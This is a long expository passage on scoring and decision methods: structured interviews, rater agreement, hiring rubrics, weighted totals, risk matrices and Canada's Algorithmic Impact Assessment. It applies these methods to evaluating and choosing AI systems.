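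Employers apply the same principle in structured interviews, where interviewers ask every applicant the same job-related questions and score the answers on a common scale. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, count 12 meta-analyses, which consistently found that structured interviews outperform unstructured ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues had already found that earlier reviews exaggerated how well most hiring methods work, because the reviews overcorrected for researchers often seeing only the people who were hired. Their revised estimates, in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), show an average correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method they compared, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

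Results vary widely between workplaces. Sackett and colleagues' figures imply that the correlation for a structured interview would fall below 0.18, no better than an average unstructured one, in about one workplace in ten. Structured interviews also have a smaller gap between the average ratings of Black and white interviewees, 0.23 standard deviations compared with 0.32 for unstructured ones. The smaller gap is consistent with less bias but doesn't prove it, because the two kinds of interview may measure different qualities.

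"Structure" also covers many practices. Levashina and colleagues checked 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010 against a list of 15 components, and a typical interview used about six. Interviewers asked every applicant the same questions in 74% of the interviews and used scales with described levels in 66%. Only 4% had a rule against interviewers discussing applicants between interviews. The evidence for structured interviews is therefore mostly evidence for common questions and described scales, and we can learn little from it about keeping scorers apart.

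There are still good reasons for committee members to score separately. If the hospital's most senior doctor announces a score of 40 and two colleagues then write down 45 and 40, the committee does not have three independent opinions. If they had all written down their scores before anyone announced one, a gap such as 40 to 80 would have given them a reason to look at the evidence again.

In *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure and the validity of job interviews*, Huffcutt (1992) found that predictions from interviews improved with standardisation up to a point and then got worse. AI evaluators can follow up odd results and still keep scores comparable if they finish and score the standard test before running any extra tests, and report the extra tests separately.

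### What agreement between scorers shows

Suppose two nurses sort the same 100 draft replies into safe and dangerous. Each marks 10 as dangerous, and they agree on 88 of the 100. That sounds impressive, but because most replies are safe, they would agree on many of them even if they marked replies at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

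If two people each mark 90% of replies as safe at random, they will both say "safe" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "dangerous" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The nurses agreed on only four dangerous replies, and each marked six as dangerous that the other considered safe. When dangerous cases are rare, as they often are in AI safety tests, a high percentage of agreement can hide disagreement about which cases are dangerous.

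Measured reliability also depends on whether the scorers saw the same evidence. The meta-analysis *Employment Interview Reliability*, which combines 125 estimates covering 32,428 people, reports an average reliability of 0.74 for interviewers who sat on the same panel and 0.44 for those who interviewed the same applicants separately. Panel members hear the same answers, so their agreement doesn't reflect how an applicant's answers vary between interviews, for example because of a bad day. The same is true of two people who grade the same transcripts of an AI model. To learn how much the score would change if someone repeated the whole assessment, a developer needs separate teams to run their own tests.

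Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the nurses were right. If both relied on an outdated drug guide, they would both approve the same dangerous dose. Two AI graders built on the same model could also miss the same errors. The hospital can check for this by mixing in replies that specialists already know are dangerous and counting how many the scorers catch.

### Rubrics in real hiring committees

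Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) followed an engineering department at an American research university, where women made up 18% of the faculty. Colleagues there had careers and loyalties at stake when they used a rubric, which experiments with invented applicants can't reproduce. In the eight years before it introduced the rubric, the department hired eight men and one woman. Over the next four years, it hired six men and three women.

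Faculty members individually rated each semifinalist from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (4) on research productivity, research impact, teaching, contributions to diversity, potential for collaboration and overall impression. Between 6 and 21 people scored each of the 62 semifinalists. At the start of the meeting to choose finalists, a colleague presented the scores and comments without naming who had given them, so that the first person to speak couldn't set the tone. Two-thirds of the survey respondents who had attended meetings both before and after the change thought this worked.

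The design can't isolate the effect of the rubric. The study had no similar department without a rubric for comparison, and other things may have changed over the 12 years, as Blair-Loy and colleagues acknowledge. Near the start of the first period, the university had already appointed equity advisers, begun diversity training for search committees and asked applicants for statements on diversity. Those measures may have taken years to have an effect. The rubric also arrived together with a new way of running meetings. And the recruitment committee chose the 62 semifinalists, 32 of them women, before the faculty filled in any rubrics, so some of the change may have come from that shortlist.

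The numbers are also very small. The increase from one woman in nine hires to three in nine is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance. If the department's four female hires had been spread at random over its 18 hires, at least three would have been among the last nine about 29% of the time.

The scores themselves are better evidence, and they show that bias probably persisted. Women received productivity scores 0.36 points lower than men with the same number of articles and years since their doctorates. An article count doesn't measure quality, so some of that gap might be legitimate. But women still scored 0.29 points lower when the researchers replaced the article count with the H-index, which accounts for citations. The gap was about 0.7 points among candidates with the lowest H-indexes, who tended to be the most junior.

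Written comments followed the same pattern. Half of the women received at least one negative comment, compared with a quarter of the men, while 32% of men and 9% of women were described with words like "outstanding". A second researcher checked the classification of comments by repeating it independently. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.62 for comments that raised doubts to 0.86 for negative ones. The researchers could therefore classify the comments fairly consistently, but kappa does not measure whether the comments were fair to the candidates.

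The department's form may help explain why bias survived. It listed the criteria but didn't describe the levels, so evaluators had to decide for themselves whether a candidate's productivity was "excellent" or "good", much as Quinn's teachers did with the vague scale. Women still became finalists at a higher rate than men (47% of female semifinalists, compared with 37% of male semifinalists). They scored higher on contributions to diversity, which may have made up for their lower research scores, and the new meeting format may have helped too. Blair-Loy and colleagues recommend that every rubric include at least one criterion that someone can also measure independently, so that a committee can check its own scores for bias, as the researchers did with productivity.

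*Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?* (Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues, 2023) follows five faculty search committees at four universities through 64 meetings and job talks. All five used rubrics, so there is no comparison group, and the researchers used their own judgment to decide when bias seemed to be present. The study can't measure how much rubrics help, but it shows in detail how committees use them.

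Undefined criteria led to inconsistent scoring early on. In one faculty search, some members marked candidates down on "research fit" because nobody in the department did similar work, and others did so because the department already had an expert in the area. Another committee had no agreed standard for "scholarly potential", and some members gave a candidate with 20 publications a high score while others gave the same candidate a low one.

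Comparing members' separate scores exposed some of these problems. When one member of a chemical engineering committee gave a candidate 46 and the other four gave between 26 and 30, they stopped to discuss why, and later scores were closer together. On another committee, a member admitted scoring a candidate highly to generate discussion, because the candidate's research was similar to their own. But closer scores aren't necessarily better. The member who gave 46 could have seen something the others missed, so a committee should ask for the evidence behind an unusual score before asking the scorer to change it.

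All five committees relied less on their rubrics as the search went on. By the final stage, members were discussing candidates' "energy levels" and accents, which appeared in none of the rubrics, and they raised different topics for different people. Culpepper and colleagues note that this is partly natural, because a committee needs something else to separate finalists who all score well on the original criteria. An AI developer could drift in the same way if it scored a model's safeguards carefully and then, months later, decided on release after a conversation about how the model "feels". If new considerations matter at that stage, the committee should add them as criteria and score every option on them.

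### Delaying the overall judgment

One strong impression can also affect unrelated scores, which psychologists call the halo effect. If System A's fluent drafts impress the hospital's committee, the committee may also score its privacy more generously. The total then includes the same impression twice.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed the mediating assessments protocol to limit this effect in decisions such as whether to buy a company. Before examining the options, the decision makers list a few distinct questions that the choice should depend on. People then gather facts and score each question separately, as far as possible without knowing the other scores. At the meeting, the group discusses one question at a time and settles every score before anyone argues for or against the whole deal. Members then make an overall judgment with all the scores in front of them.

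For the hospital, one team would score accuracy and another would score safeguards, and neither would recommend a system. The final choice would still be a holistic judgment, so members could prefer the system with the lower total, but they would have to choose with the separate scores in front of them.

Kahneman took the idea from his work for the Israeli army in the 1950s. He had interviewers score recruits on six traits, one at a time, and only then close their eyes and imagine how good a soldier each would be. By his later account, the six scores together predicted performance much better than the army's earlier interviews had, and the delayed impression did about as well as the six scores. This suggests that intuition can be useful when it comes after the separate scores, but it is a single case, and one where the army could eventually see how its recruits turned out.

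Research on interviews supports some parts of the protocol better than others. Huffcutt found that scoring several specified criteria seemed to work better than giving one overall rating, which supports breaking the decision into parts. There is little evidence on keeping assessors apart, because so few of the interviews that Levashina and colleagues examined had a rule against discussing applicants. Huffcutt also found that combining ratings mechanically worked better than doing so by judgment, which counts against the protocol's last step.

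## How scores and weights become a total

A committee that combines its ratings mechanically still has to choose a formula, usually a weighted sum. A weight has no meaning until someone has fixed the scale it applies to, so scores and weights don't separate evidence from priorities as neatly as they seem to.

### The link between scale and weight

Suppose a committee scores two AI systems, A and B, on safeguards and benefit, each from 0 to 100, and gives both criteria a weight of 0.5. A scores 60 on safeguards and 90 on benefit, while B scores 80 and 75. B has the higher weighted total, 77.5 to 75.

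Then a member points out that every system on the market would score between 70 and 95 for benefit, so most of the scale is unused. The committee rescales the benefit scores so that 70 becomes 0 and 95 becomes 100. A's benefit score becomes 80, because 90 is four-fifths of the way from 70 to 95, and B's becomes 20.

| | Safeguards | Benefit | Total | Benefit, rescaled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
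| Option A | 60 | 90 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| Option B | 80 | 75 | 77.5 | 20 | 50 |

A now wins by 70 to 50, although the systems and the weights are the same as before. Each old point of benefit has become four new ones, so benefit counts four times as much at the same weight of 0.5. To keep its original priorities, the committee would have had to change the weights to 0.8 for safeguards and 0.2 for benefit, and B would then have won by 68 to 64.

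In general, if performance L scores 0 and performance H scores 100, one extra unit of performance adds

100w / (H − L)

points to the total, where w is the weight. Halving the range therefore has the same effect as doubling the weight. Moving both ends of the scale by the same amount is harmless, because every option's total then rises or falls equally.

Steele and colleagues (2009), in *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making*, point out that in all methods that use a weighted average, the ranking depends on the scoring scales if the weights stay constant. These methods include the popular analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria and options two at a time.

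To set weights, the committee has to compare specific changes. For example, it could ask whether going from the worst safeguards on the scale to the best is worth as much as going from the least benefit to the most. Someone could reasonably say yes if benefit runs from 0 to 100 and no if it runs from 70 to 95, so "safeguards matter as much as benefit" is not enough to set a weight.

Some committees use the best and worst options under consideration to set the ends of each scale, so the list of options also affects the result. Suppose a third system joins A and B and scores 20 for safeguards and 70 for benefit on the original scales, worse than both on each criterion. The safeguards scale then runs from 20 to 80 and the benefit scale from 70 to 90, and A beats B by 83 to 63. If the third system had scored 55 and 30 instead, it would still have been worse than both on each criterion, but B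 would have beaten A by 88 to 60. Fixing the ends of each scale before anyone knows the options prevents this.

### When the weights matter

This seems to conflict with Dawes's finding that equal weights, and even random ones, often predict better than experts. Correlations among the criteria explain the apparent conflict.

Take two criteria, x and y, and standardise them so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Neither then has extra influence just because its scores are more spread out. Let r be the correlation between them. One committee puts most of the weight on x, and another weights the two equally:

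T = 0.8x + 0.2y

U = 0.5x + 0.5y

The variances of the two totals, and the covariance between them, are

var(T) = 0.8² + 0.2² + 2(0.8)(0.2)r = 0.68 + 0.32r

var(U) = 0.5² + 0.5² + 2(0.5)(0.5)r = 0.5 + 0.5r

cov(T, U) = (0.8)(0.5) + (0.2)(0.5) + [(0.8)(0.5) + (0.2)(0.5)]r = 0.5 + 0.5r

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. Here the covariance happens to equal var(U), so the correlation between the totals simplifies to

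√[(0.5 + 0.5r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)]

The last column of the table gives the share of pairs of options that the two committees would rank in opposite orders if the scores follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation between the criteria | Correlation between the totals | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.94 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% |
| −0.8 | 0.49 | 34% |

Many prediction tasks resemble the first row. Students with good grades tend to have good test scores, so a strong applicant ranks near the top under almost any sensible weights. If two sets of weights rank applicants differently, later results can show which set predicted better.

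Benefit and risk are more likely to resemble the last row. The abilities that make an AI model useful can also make it dangerous, so models that score well on benefit may tend to score badly on safety. Shortlisting strengthens this pattern. Once a committee drops every option that another beats on both criteria, one of any two remaining options scores higher on benefit and the other scores higher on safety. With only two such options, like A and B, the correlation is exactly −1, so equal weights on standardised scores always produce a tie.

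Choosing equal weights in this situation is still a value judgment, because it means counting one step on the safeguards scale as worth one step on the benefit scale.

The simulation study *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (1998) assumed that people's stated weights were right on average but contained random error. In every case, equal weights led to substantially worse decisions than weights based on people's judgments, even when people had only ranked the criteria by importance. Asking how many times more important one criterion was than another worked better than ranking when the errors were small or moderate, and equally well when they were large.

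The two results are compatible because Dawes's rules had to predict an outcome, while the simulated decisions had to match what someone wanted. But the simulation doesn't show that weights are reliable when they come from a committee that already favours one option, because the errors in those weights would be biased toward that option.

Scoring and weighting also involve judgments about whose preferences to use, as the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for UK officials, warns. Candidates include experts, ministers, senior officials, the general public and the people directly affected. The manual tells analysts to address the question explicitly but doesn't choose between these groups.

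### Murphy and Matthews's 64 factors

Even a scheme with no stated weights has weights built into its arithmetic. Murphy and Matthews designed their framework to reduce bias in companies' AI risk ratings. Teams that want to launch a product have reasons to call its risks manageable, and people tend to hold on to a first impression of "low risk". Assessors using the framework therefore check whether anyone has tested a system for bias, how diverse the affected population is and how often similar incidents have happened, rather than guessing how likely the system is to treat people unfairly.

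The framework sorts its 64 factors into seven categories, such as data risks and third-party risks, and treats each factor as evidence about either likelihood or impact. Assessors rate likelihood, impact and the effectiveness of controls from 1 to 5. Murphy and Matthews suggest that a company might then calculate

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

| Likelihood | Impact | Control effectiveness | Risk score |
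|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Under this formula, a very likely and very serious harm with top-rated controls has zero risk and ranks below an unlikely and trivial harm with poor controls. This happens because the formula treats a 5, which is only the best rating on the scale, as perfect protection. A company could avoid this by estimating the share of harm its controls prevent. If the best controls prevented 95%, the serious risk would score 5 × 5 × 0.05 = 1.25 and rank above the trivial one. Murphy and Matthews say only that a calculation "may follow" this structure, so a company could replace the formula and keep the factors.

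The method for turning factors into ratings is harder to repair. As a rule of thumb, assessors start at 1 and add a point for each relevant factor. In Murphy and Matthews's example, a system that might expose sensitive data has many users, and its data is very sensitive and very valuable. With these three impact factors, its impact rating is at least 4.

Nothing about the system itself requires exactly three factors. A different author might have combined "very sensitive" and "very valuable" into one factor, or split "very sensitive" into health data and financial data. Each choice gives the same system a different risk score, even if likelihood stays at 4 and control effectiveness at 2.

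| How the list divides the same facts | Impact rating | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 3 | 7.2 |
| Three factors | 4 | 9.6 |
| Four factors | 5 | 12.0 |

Splitting a factor in two therefore doubles the weight of whatever it measures. The 64 factors average about nine per category, but four relevant factors already produce the maximum rating of 5, so a system with seven would get the same rating as a system with four.

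Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that likelihood and impact factors can overlap, but argue that small overlaps matter little because their scoring is additive. Their formula adds points to each rating but then multiplies the two ratings, so a fact that counts towards both can raise a risk from 3 × 3 = 9 to 4 × 4 = 16 before controls are taken into account.

They defend the one-point guideline as "not rigid". Assessors should ideally base their ratings mainly on expertise and context, and can adjust them when a factor is only partly present or when factors interact. This fairly answers the charge that the count is arbitrary, since assessors don't have to accept a silly result. But it also brings back the discretion that the factors were supposed to reduce. A team that wants to launch can decide that a factor is only partly present, and a reader who sees only the final score of 3 won't know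 that the count came to 4.

The framework may still be useful as a checklist. An outsider can verify whether a company has tested for bias far more easily than whether a rating of "likelihood 2" is right. But Murphy and Matthews admit that the framework still needs testing in practice. A company could have two teams rate the same systems, one with the factors and one without, and then compare both sets of ratings with the incidents that followed. Until someone runs a test like this, a company should publish its answers on individual factors alongside any total.

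### What risk matrices lose

Murphy and Matthews keep the two ratings of the ordinary likelihood-by-impact matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox asked whether such matrices rank risks in the same order as a calculation would. The blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that Cox proved they do so only if the matrix meets certain conditions, although many people assume that the two orders match.

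A small matrix shows what can go wrong. Suppose a company divides probabilities at 50% and losses at £50 million. It rates a risk "high" if both its probability and its loss are above these thresholds, "medium" if only one is, and "low" if neither is.

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing errors | 65% | £10 million | Medium | £6.5 million |
| Leak of customer data | 40% | £35 million | Low | £14 million |
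| Failure of a safety system | 10% | £65 million | Medium | £6.5 million |

The "low" risk has more than twice the expected loss of either "medium" risk. In each row, the probability in per cent and the loss in millions add up to 75. Whenever that is true of a set of risks, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one. A company that used the matrix to choose between a "low" and a "medium" risk would do worse than by choosing at random.

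Cox warned that this can happen when probability and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms are rarer. AI risks plausibly fit this pattern, since they range from constant small errors to catastrophes that may never happen. As with weighted totals, a negative correlation makes the choice of boundaries matter most.

A matrix also discards differences within a cell. A 1% chance and a 49% chance of losing £40 million both count as "low", although the second has an expected loss 49 times as large.

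One of Cox's conditions is that a "high" cell must not share a side with a "low" cell, because the matrix would otherwise rank some risks in the wrong order. Expected loss rises along the shared side, so a risk just inside the "low" cell at the end where it is highest is larger than a risk just inside the "high" cell at the other end. A matrix therefore needs a middle category between the two, though this doesn't make rankings within that category reliable.

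*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. The paper favours fully quantitative methods, including attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker must complete. This is good advice when people can estimate the probability of each step. For a new kind of AI attack, those probabilities may also be guesses. Even then, a range such as 1 to 20% shows how uncertain the guess is, unlike a rating of 2.

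Practitioners have defended the matrix on other grounds. Talbot (2018) argues that it gets people talking, keeps workshops on track, makes priorities somewhat more consistent and shows complicated risks at a glance. He says the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. He accepts that users who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings.

Most of these benefits could be real even if Cox is entirely right, because they concern the meeting rather than the ranking. But a simple list of risks with estimated probabilities and losses could also start a discussion while keeping the numbers. A company that has such estimates gains little by sorting them into boxes. If it has only rough impressions, it can use a matrix to help decide what to investigate, but shouldn't use one to settle which of two serious risks gets the money.

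### Averages, worst scores and vetoes

A committee that doesn't want a high score on one criterion to make up for a low score on another can judge each system by its lowest score, or it can set a veto, which rejects any system that scores below a minimum on one criterion. For example, a committee scoring three systems might veto any that score below 50 for safeguards.

| System | Safeguards | Privacy | Benefit | Average | Worst score | Passes the veto |
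|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 90 | 96 | **72** | 30 | No |
| Q | 60 | 60 | 66 | 62 | **60** | Yes |
| R | 54 | 60 | 96 | 70 | 54 | Yes |

P has the best average, and Q has the best worst score. If the committee applies the veto and then picks the remaining system with the best average, R wins. The committee can therefore justify any of the three systems with the same nine scores, so it should choose its rule before it sees them.

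The right rule for combining scores depends partly on how harm happens. If a system causes several independent losses, such as wasted staff time and refunds to customers, the losses add up and a weighted sum makes sense. If an attacker can choose between several ways into a system, strong protection on one route doesn't compensate for weak protection on another, so the worst score is a better guide.

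Layers of defence combine differently again. If two independent filters each stop 90% of attacks, only 1% of attacks get past both. Together the filters stop 99%, although their average score and worst score are both 90%. But if both filters miss the same attacks, the combined figure is also 90%. Evaluators have to test the layers together to find the actual figure.

Judging a system by its worst score still depends on how each criterion is scaled. The committee has to believe that 54 for safeguards is worse than 60 for privacy, and rescaling either criterion could reverse that. A system also looks worse when evaluators score it on more criteria. Suppose its true score is 60 on every criterion, but each measured score contains independent random error with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of three scores will average about 52, and the lowest of ten about 45.

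A veto avoids comparing criteria, because each minimum applies to only one scale, but it makes small differences near the minimum decisive. With the same measurement error, a system whose true score is 55 would fall below a minimum of 50 about 31% of the time. Adding vetoes increases the chance of rejecting a good system. Five independent tests that each wrongly fail a safe system 5% of the time would together reject it 23% of the time. That error rate may be acceptable if the harm is severe and irreversible, but somebody has to make that judgment. A committee can reduce the error by repeating the test when a result falls close to the minimum.

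### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government uses a points total to decide how strictly to supervise its own automated systems. Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit or a permit. They answer a questionnaire at the design stage and again before the system goes into use, and must publish the final results.

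The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. An earlier version had 51 questions worth up to 126 points. The maximum score for each area acts as a rough weight.

| Area | Maximum points now | Share of total now | Share in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13% | 21% |
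| System | 17 | 10% | 0% |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9% | 5% |
| Decision | 8 | 5% | 6% |
| Impact | 52 | 31% | 33% |
| Data | 55 | 33% | 35% |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, and whether the decision can be reversed. The data questions cover topics such as personal information and security classification, and can add slightly more to the total than the impact questions.

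A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consulting affected groups, checking data quality and giving people a way to appeal. If a department gets at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, puts the system at one of four levels.

The level determines the department's duties. The table lists some of the main duties in the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government has since amended the directive, but according to its 2026 guidance, peer review and human involvement still vary with the level.

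| Level | Share of maximum score | Peer review | Who makes the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Can be the system | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Can be the system | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

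Suppose a system has a risk score of 90, or 53% of the maximum, and 61 of the 77 mitigation points. That is 79%, too low for a deduction, so the system stays at Level III. With one more mitigation point, for example for a consultation, the department can deduct 15%, which lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. Under the 2023 duties, the department would then no longer need a human to make the final decision or approval from its head for the system. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would avoid this jump.

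Because the area scores are added together, a low score in one area can also offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum for both impact and decision but no other points would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts it at Level II, officially "moderate impact". A system with no points for data and the maximum in every other area would reach only 67% and Level III. These are extreme cases, since real systems would probably score points in several areas. But no scoring rule places a system at Level IV because its effects on people are severe and irreversible, even though the directive describes Level IV decisions in those terms.

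Missing information can lower the score as well. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for risk questions, where a department that hasn't investigated a danger gets fewer points than one that has found it.

Outside experts provide some protection against bad answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by checking the answers against the evidence and confirming the level. If they find discrepancies, they should stop until the department has addressed them. But peer review is compulsory only at Level II and above. A department that wrongly places its system at Level I can therefore avoid the review most likely to catch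 the mistake.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives 30 risk points to a system that helps manage employment insurance work. That put the system at Level I, so the department did not have to get a peer review or tell people about the system. On the earlier scale of 126 points, 30 would be 24% of the maximum, and three more points would mean Level II. On the present scale, it would be 18%. Without a compulsory review, readers largely have to rely on the department's own account, though there is no sign that its answers were wrong.

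Publication of the assessments has been patchy. In 2024, *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article in The Conversation, reported that 18 had been published since 2019. The law professor Teresa Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be public "and some are".

Comparing those 18 with the 409 systems in the government's first AI register, published in November 2025, would exaggerate the shortfall. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that departments used 86% of the registered systems internally, and the directive covers only systems involved in decisions about clients. Some registered systems were also still in development. Das and colleagues mainly criticize the register for describing the technology but giving little information about the training, discretion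 and uncertainty involved in using it. That omission matters for the assessment too, because a "human decision" at Level III protects people only if the official has the time and knowledge to disagree with the system.

The government's own reviewers have found problems with the directive's coverage and enforcement. The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'* describes an unpublished internal report that found the directive too narrow. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a statement that the system complies. The 2026 guidance requires departments to approve their assessments.

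The same review proposed banning some uses, such as inferring people's emotions to judge their risk or skills. A ban works as a veto, so no number of mitigation points could offset a prohibited use. Officials also suggested asking departments whether a system's effectiveness outweighs its potential impacts. Answering requires a judgment about the whole trade-off, even if the answer then counts for only a few points among many.

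None of these reviews tested whether systems with higher scores cause more harm. The fourth review proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff override the system. With those records, the government could check whether Level III systems cause more serious problems than Level I systems, and whether the 15% deduction goes to systems whose safeguards work.

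## How people set weights and shift them toward a preferred choice

Canadian officials built weights into their questionnaire when they decided how many points each answer was worth. Other users of weighted scoring ask experts, managers or the public how much each criterion matters, and the answers depend partly on how they ask. Two people with the same priorities can give different weights because one started from the most important criterion and the other from the least. People who already prefer an option can also set weights that favour it, sometimes without noticing.

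### Swing weighting and the tradeoff procedure

Swing weighting is a common way to turn priorities into weights. It asks people to compare specific improvements, since a weight means little until someone has fixed the ends of the scale. A member of the hospital's committee would go through four steps:

1. Imagine a system that scores 0 for accuracy, safeguards and privacy.
2. Choose the one criterion you would most like to raise from 0 to 100 while the others stay at 0. Suppose you choose safeguards. Give that improvement, or "swing", 100 points.
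3. Compare the other swings with it. If raising accuracy from 0 to 100 would be worth 60% as much, give it 60 points. If privacy would be worth 40% as much, give it 40.
4. Divide each number by the total of 200. The weights are 0.5 for safeguards, 0.3 for accuracy and 0.2 for privacy.

The hospital's committee began with these weights, before the medical director swapped two of them. Under the original weights, System B led 70 to 61.

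The tradeoff procedure gets at the same weights by asking people when two options would be equally good. One imaginary system scores 100 for safeguards and 0 for accuracy. Another scores 100 for accuracy, and the member adjusts its safeguards score, x, until neither system seems better. Both score the same for privacy, so it drops out:

100w(safeguards) = x·w(safeguards) + 100w(accuracy)

If the member settles on x = 40, the weight on accuracy must be 0.6 times the weight on safeguards, the same ratio as before. The questions are harder to answer, but people have to say what they would give up.

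In other methods, people state directly how important each criterion is. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, warn that if people ignore the range of outcomes on each criterion, their weights may express general attitudes rather than trade-offs. Suppose a new option widens the gap between the cheapest and most expensive choices from €100,000 to €500,000. The weight on cost should rise to match, but in experiments people often adjust it too little. Training people and showing them the ranges both reduce this error.

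### Where people start affects where they finish

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

Weighting methods give people a starting number that acts as an anchor. In Swing, people first give 100 points to the most important criterion. In the simple multi-attribute rating technique (SMART), they first give 10 points to the least important one and work upwards. Someone who adjusts too little from the anchor will therefore rate the less important criteria too highly in Swing and the more important ones too low in SMART, which makes the weights too similar in both cases.

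Suppose the committee member's real weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the member moves each rating only halfway from the starting value to the correct one. Swing starts at 100, so the ratings come out as 100, 80 and 70 instead of 100, 60 and 40. SMART starts at 10, so they come out as 17.5, 12.5 and 10 instead of 25, 15 and 10.

| | Safeguards | Accuracy | Privacy | System B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
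| Real priorities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 9.0 |
| Swing, with adjustments that stop halfway | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| SMART, with adjustments that stop halfway | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 5.6 |

System B still wins, but an honest error has removed more than half of its lead under Swing.

Experiments show the same pattern. In *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022) asked university students to weight the criteria for choosing a mode of transport. As in the table, SMART gave lower weights than Swing to the least important criteria and higher weights to the most important. The method therefore affects the weights, but we can't tell from this experiment which method is more accurate, because nobody knows a student's "true" weight for comfort or cost. The evidence that both methods flatten weights comes mainly from an earlier experiment by Rezaei,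 in which people estimated quantities with known answers.

The students also used the best-worst method, which Rezaei invented. People using it compare the most important criterion with all the others, and then all the others with the least important, so the two anchors pull in opposite directions. The resulting weights were more spread out than those from Swing or SMART. Reduced anchoring could explain the wider spread, but so could a tendency of the method to exaggerate differences.

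The same group in Delft later ran a better test. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 participants weight three features of an apartment with different versions of the tradeoff procedure. One version compared the other features with the most important one, another compared them with the least important, and a third used both. The choice of reference feature shouldn't affect the weights, since the participant's priorities are the same each time.

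Sun and colleagues found a significant anchoring effect, and using both reference features reduced it. They could detect it without knowing anyone's true weights, because two different sets of weights from the same person cannot both express one fixed set of priorities. A committee can run the same check by having each member set weights twice, starting from opposite ends, and discussing any large gap.

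### How the list of criteria affects the weights

Dividing a criterion into parts tends to increase its total weight, even when the parts cover nothing new. Psychologists call this splitting bias. Suppose the hospital replaces accuracy with "correct medical facts" and "correct reading of the patient's question". Members who would have given accuracy 0.3 might give the two parts 0.5 between them. If the weights for safeguards and privacy shrank in proportion, System A would win by about 69 to 67.

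All five experiments on splitting criteria that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed found a difference between split and unsplit weights. In some studies, the difference appeared even after researchers told participants to avoid it. This is a bigger worry than one committee member's eccentric weight, because whoever writes the list of criteria can influence everyone's weights.

One remedy is to weight the broad criteria first and then divide each weight among its parts, but this can give too little weight to each part of a criterion that has many. If a committee gives "safety" and "benefit" 0.5 each, and safety has five parts while benefit has one, each part of safety gets 0.1 on average and benefit's single part gets 0.5. Some analysts hide the parts until people have weighted the broad criteria, so that a long list under one heading doesn't attract extra weight.

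Equalising bias, the tendency to give everything similar weight, has weaker support. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people divided money between investments or probability between possible events. In a large group, the average weight on each of n criteria also tends to be close to 1/n, but this can happen even when nobody weights the criteria equally. If half the committee weights safety at 0.8 and benefit at 0.2, and the other half does the reverse, both averages are 0.5.

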